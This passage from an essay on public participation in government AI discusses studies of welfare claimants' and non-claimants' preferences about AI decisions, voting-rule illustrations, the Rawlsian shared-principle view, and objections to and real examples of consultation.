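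People also seem to value being heard. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think it fairer, but letting the group discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of groups changed nothing. The members may have valued the discussion itself, or it may have convinced them that no better division was available.

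A more practical argument for asking claimants what they want is that other people can't work it out. The best evidence for this is *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which reports three studies of 3,249 people.

### What claimants and other people would accept

The first study, in 2022, used a sample of Americans that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants compared a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a welfare application with an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but make 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. They rated all 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought someone in the other group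 would.

Later that year Dong and colleagues ran a similar study in the UK about Universal Credit, with nearly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants. The AI cut a four-week wait by up to three weeks but made up to 20 per cent more wrongful rejections. This time the researchers paid people 3 pence for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average.

| | US study | UK study |
|---|---|---|
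| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted per week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' rating of AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guess about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guess about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

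The third row compares how much an extra week saved raised the rating with how much an extra percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered it. It does not mean that most people would accept AI on those terms. Suppose an American gave an AI program a rating of 40. If the program became a week faster but its rate of wrongful rejections rose by 2.4 percentage points, she would still rate it at about 40 and prefer the public servant. In the UK study, people slightly preferred public servants even when the AI was as fast and accurate, giving the AI an average rating of 45.4.

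Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when they were paid. The researchers also found no good evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon.

Some of the UK participants were told that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of other participants. An agency therefore can't rely on a right of appeal to gain public support, though an appeal can still get a wrongly rejected claimant her money.

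The gaps between the average ratings of claimants and non-claimants are consistent but modest, and far smaller than the differences among claimants themselves. When AI and officials performed equally well, the UK ratings had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If both groups' ratings followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would rate AI lower than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56 per cent of the time.

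The final study, in December 2024, makes the differences between the groups harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues showed 800 Americans, half of them claimants, 30 pairs of AI programs and asked them to choose one from each pair. The programs shortened a 40-day wait by up to 50 per cent and raised the chance of a wrongful rejection by up to 50 per cent. Participants could not choose a public servant instead, so the study measured what they wanted from an AI program but not whether they wanted AI at all. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of these features changed the chance that people chose a program.

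| Feature of the program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more wrongful rejections | −12 | −11 |
| 30% more wrongful rejections | −35 | −39 |
| 50% more wrongful rejections | −58 | −64 |
| 10% faster | +1 | +6 |
| 30% faster | +7 | +12 |
| 50% faster | +11 | +19 |

Claimants and non-claimants objected about equally to small increases in wrongful rejections, and non-claimants objected more to increases of 30 per cent or above, even though claimants are the ones who would suffer them. The groups differed more on speed, to which claimants gave about half as much weight as non-claimants did. For each percentage point of time saved, claimants would accept 0.2 percentage points more wrongful rejections and non-claimants 0.3.

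Claimants' weight on wrongful rejections was only 9 per cent smaller than non-claimants', while their weight on speed fell short by a larger proportion. Less consistent choices by claimants would have shrunk both weights equally, so inconsistency alone does not explain the difference. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise. The study could not identify them because the programs differed only in speed and accuracy.

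The two groups' guesses about each other were also less one-sided than in the UK study. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed by 8.2 points and about wrongful rejections by 4.9 points. Claimants judged non-claimants' views on speed fairly well but underestimated their concern about wrongful rejections by 8.0 points. The UK study therefore clearly supports the idea that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them, but this study supports it only partly.

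### How an average can hide a minority

In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong warns policymakers against assuming that average opinion represents everyone concerned. To illustrate the problem, all 100 residents of a hypothetical town vote on three proposals. Twenty are claimants and 80 are not, the same proportions as in the first American study.

| Proposal | Claimants in favour | Others in favour | Equal votes | Claimants' votes count triple | Most claimants must agree |
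|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI decide claims faster, with more wrongful refusals | 6 of 20 | 48 of 80 | Passes, 54–46 | Fails, 66–74 | Fails |
| Check all payments against wage records | 9 of 20 | 76 of 80 | Passes, 85–15 | Passes, 103–37 | Fails |
| Take applications only online | 12 of 20 | 50 of 80 | Passes, 62–38 | Passes, 86–54 | Passes |

The agency could truthfully announce that 54 per cent of residents support faster AI decisions, although 70 per cent of claimants oppose them. The result also depends on the sample. Support would fall to 45 per cent if the agency surveyed equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants, as the UK study nearly did, and each group answered in the same proportions as before.

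The town could give claimants extra votes because they have more at stake. The AI proposal fails once a claimant's vote counts more than twice as much as another resident's. However, it is hard to decide how many votes each claimant should have. If a claimant could lose $3,000 and a taxpayer could save $100, the claimant has 30 times as much money at stake. But with 30 votes each, the 20 claimants would have 600 of the town's 680 votes and could decide almost everything.

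A veto doesn't require a number, but it lets 11 claimants block a wage check that 85 residents want and that may be a reasonable way to protect public money. The town could limit the veto to proposals that would seriously harm claimants, but somebody would then have to decide which proposals qualify.

Online-only applications pass under every rule, although the eight claimants who oppose them may be the ones without internet access. South Africa's relief grant shut out people without access. Giving claimants more votes, or even a veto, does not protect a minority among them.

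### The shared-principle view

The shared-principle view offers those eight people more, because it requires a rule that they could accept too. Its supporters start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality. Even a government that had found the correct moral theory could not persuade everyone of it, and building the theory into AI would impose some people's values on others. They therefore look for principles that people can accept as fair despite these disagreements, using two ideas from the philosopher John Rawls.

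In an overlapping consensus, people support the same principle for different reasons. One person may believe that human life is sacred and another that the state has a contract with its citizens, but both can agree that an agency must not leave a family without food while it checks a form. Human rights are the best-developed example, although widely supported rights, such as those against violence, give an agency less guidance on whom to help first than rights to housing or an income, which have less support.

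Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose rules without knowing their own position in society or moral beliefs. Someone choosing between application systems this way might be a claimant with no internet connection, so she would probably insist on a telephone line or an office. She might also be a taxpayer, so she would be unlikely to abolish the wage check, but she could accept it if claimants got notice and time to reply.

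People tend to agree less on principles once these become specific. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they were converging on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what these meant. An agency cannot ignore such differences, because measures of fairness usually conflict when groups have different base rates. Many of the guidelines came from companies, and few came from Africa or South and Central America, so they are poor evidence of what affected people would accept.

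The veil of ignorance also depends on imagination. A minister using it has to picture herself as a claimant. Dong and colleagues paid non-claimants to do the same, and many got it wrong. Officials can use the veil to rule out some designs, but they still need to ask claimants how a delay or a wrongful refusal would affect them. They would need to ask even if they inferred values from past decisions, as researchers did for Mexico's cash programme, because those decisions may have been unjust.

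Citizens could instead vote on the principles. An actual vote has more authority than an imagined agreement, but the town would again have to decide how much each person's vote should count.

### Objections to participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that broader and deeper public participation in AI is redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. Voters elect legislators, agencies carry out the law, and courts and auditors check the results. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

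Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many choices open, and that the people affected may have had little influence on the laws. Smart Check supports their argument, since city staff rather than elected councillors settled its design. Wielinga and Buijsman add that Himmelreich accepts coercion as a reason to demand democratic authority, and fraud systems coerce people. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also answer the sceptics. They identify eight arguments that they consider misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

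In government, involving the public and making administration more democratic may overlap more than they appear to. A city that had to publish a system's task and target and hear from claimants before signing a contract would do both.

Himmelreich also calls the demand for participation "morally myopic". The Dutch childcare benefits affair suggests how a narrow focus on AI could mislead people. A panel of parents might have improved the tax administration's risk model without discussing the rule that made families repay their whole benefit. Participants therefore need to be free to discuss the policy as well as the software.

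Participation takes time and money, which the worst-off people often lack. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight partly for this reason, combined with better ways for people to contest decisions about them. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, found that AI's opacity, its tendency to change and the resources it requires also hinder meaningful engagement.

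Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them mainly to help govern a system rather than design it, because governing takes less work and gives them more control. They acknowledge that some claimants will be unable to take part, so officials will need other ways to learn what those people need.

Affected people also disagree among themselves, and a vote may not resolve the disagreement. Suppose an agency asks three equally sized groups of claimants to rank three aims for a new system.

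| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | Fast payment | Few mistakes | Privacy |
| Disabled claimants | Few mistakes | Privacy | Fast payment |
| Self-employed people | Privacy | Fast payment | Few mistakes |

Two of the three groups prefer fast payment to few mistakes, two prefer few mistakes to privacy, and two prefer privacy to fast payment. Whichever aim the agency chooses, two-thirds of the panel would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

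Parliaments face the same difficulty, so it is not a special reason to exclude claimants. But it is a reason for a panel to report what each group wants and why, instead of a single ranking. An agency that knows the reasons may find a design that avoids the choice, such as paying people promptly while it corrects mistakes.

Future claimants cannot attend the consultation. If a quarter of claimants leave a benefit each year and new people replace them, about 32 per cent of those the agency consulted will still be claiming after four years. People who expect to claim soon may not be good substitutes, since in the UK study they were no better than other non-claimants at predicting claimants' views. An agency can reduce the problem by renewing its panel regularly and reconsidering its choice of target on fixed dates.

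Officials may also use consultation to legitimise a decision they have already made. Wielinga and Buijsman cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who warns that including marginalised people can serve those in charge more than it serves the participants. For example, a committee of claimants might help an agency introduce a system smoothly without gaining anything for claimants. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, then went ahead despite their objections.

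Companies can shape participation too. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence its models. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, possibly from outside the technology industry.

An agency can less easily use a panel to make its decisions look publicly supported if it must consult the panel before choosing the task, publish the panel's advice and explain any refusal to follow it. Wielinga and Buijsman also recommend recording participants' views so that others can check whether those views had any effect.

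### What participation has changed

Proposals for public participation are much easier to find than public systems whose objectives participation has changed. In *AI of, by, and for the People*, Gilbert and Rutner suggest that the public should decide how government models behave and hold companies responsible for making the models behave that way. They offer no results, and Gilbert runs the company that promotes the plan.

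Los Angeles's homeless services authority used a questionnaire to score people's vulnerability when allocating housing. Researchers studying how to revise the scoring shared early findings with the authority's Lived Experience Advisory Board and a forum of homeless young people, and listened to what they needed (*CESTTRR Final Report*, 2023). The authority then began planning a new version. The Markup's *L.A. is changing how it scores vulnerability of unhoused people* (2024) quotes the authority's spokesperson as admitting that the old one had "shortcomings related to equity" and was long and insensitive to trauma.

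By then the authority had stopped requiring scores for interim housing and time-limited subsidies, but it still required them for permanent housing. Homeless people may have influenced these changes, but so may the researchers and the system's other critics. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), based partly on interviews with Los Angeles policymakers, found them open to using AI to help match people with housing. It also identified possible gaps between what such tools deliver and the fairness, efficiency and transparency policymakers want.

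Allegheny County has changed the objective of the system that scores applicants for supportive housing on a 10-point scale. Its *AHA Methodology Report* (2026) describes a new version that also predicts applicants' risk of future homelessness. The county's stated reason is evidence that its housing programmes almost eliminate this risk, so including it should direct places to people whom housing is likely to help. This is a sensible use of research, but it does not show that public participation worked. Applicants might well have views on the underlying choice between housing the people who would benefit most and housing those who are worst off now.

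Claimants' views had their clearest effect on a safeguard. The DWP gave their feedback as one reason it stopped routinely suspending flagged claims. This changed what happened to people after a flag, but not what the model was built to detect.
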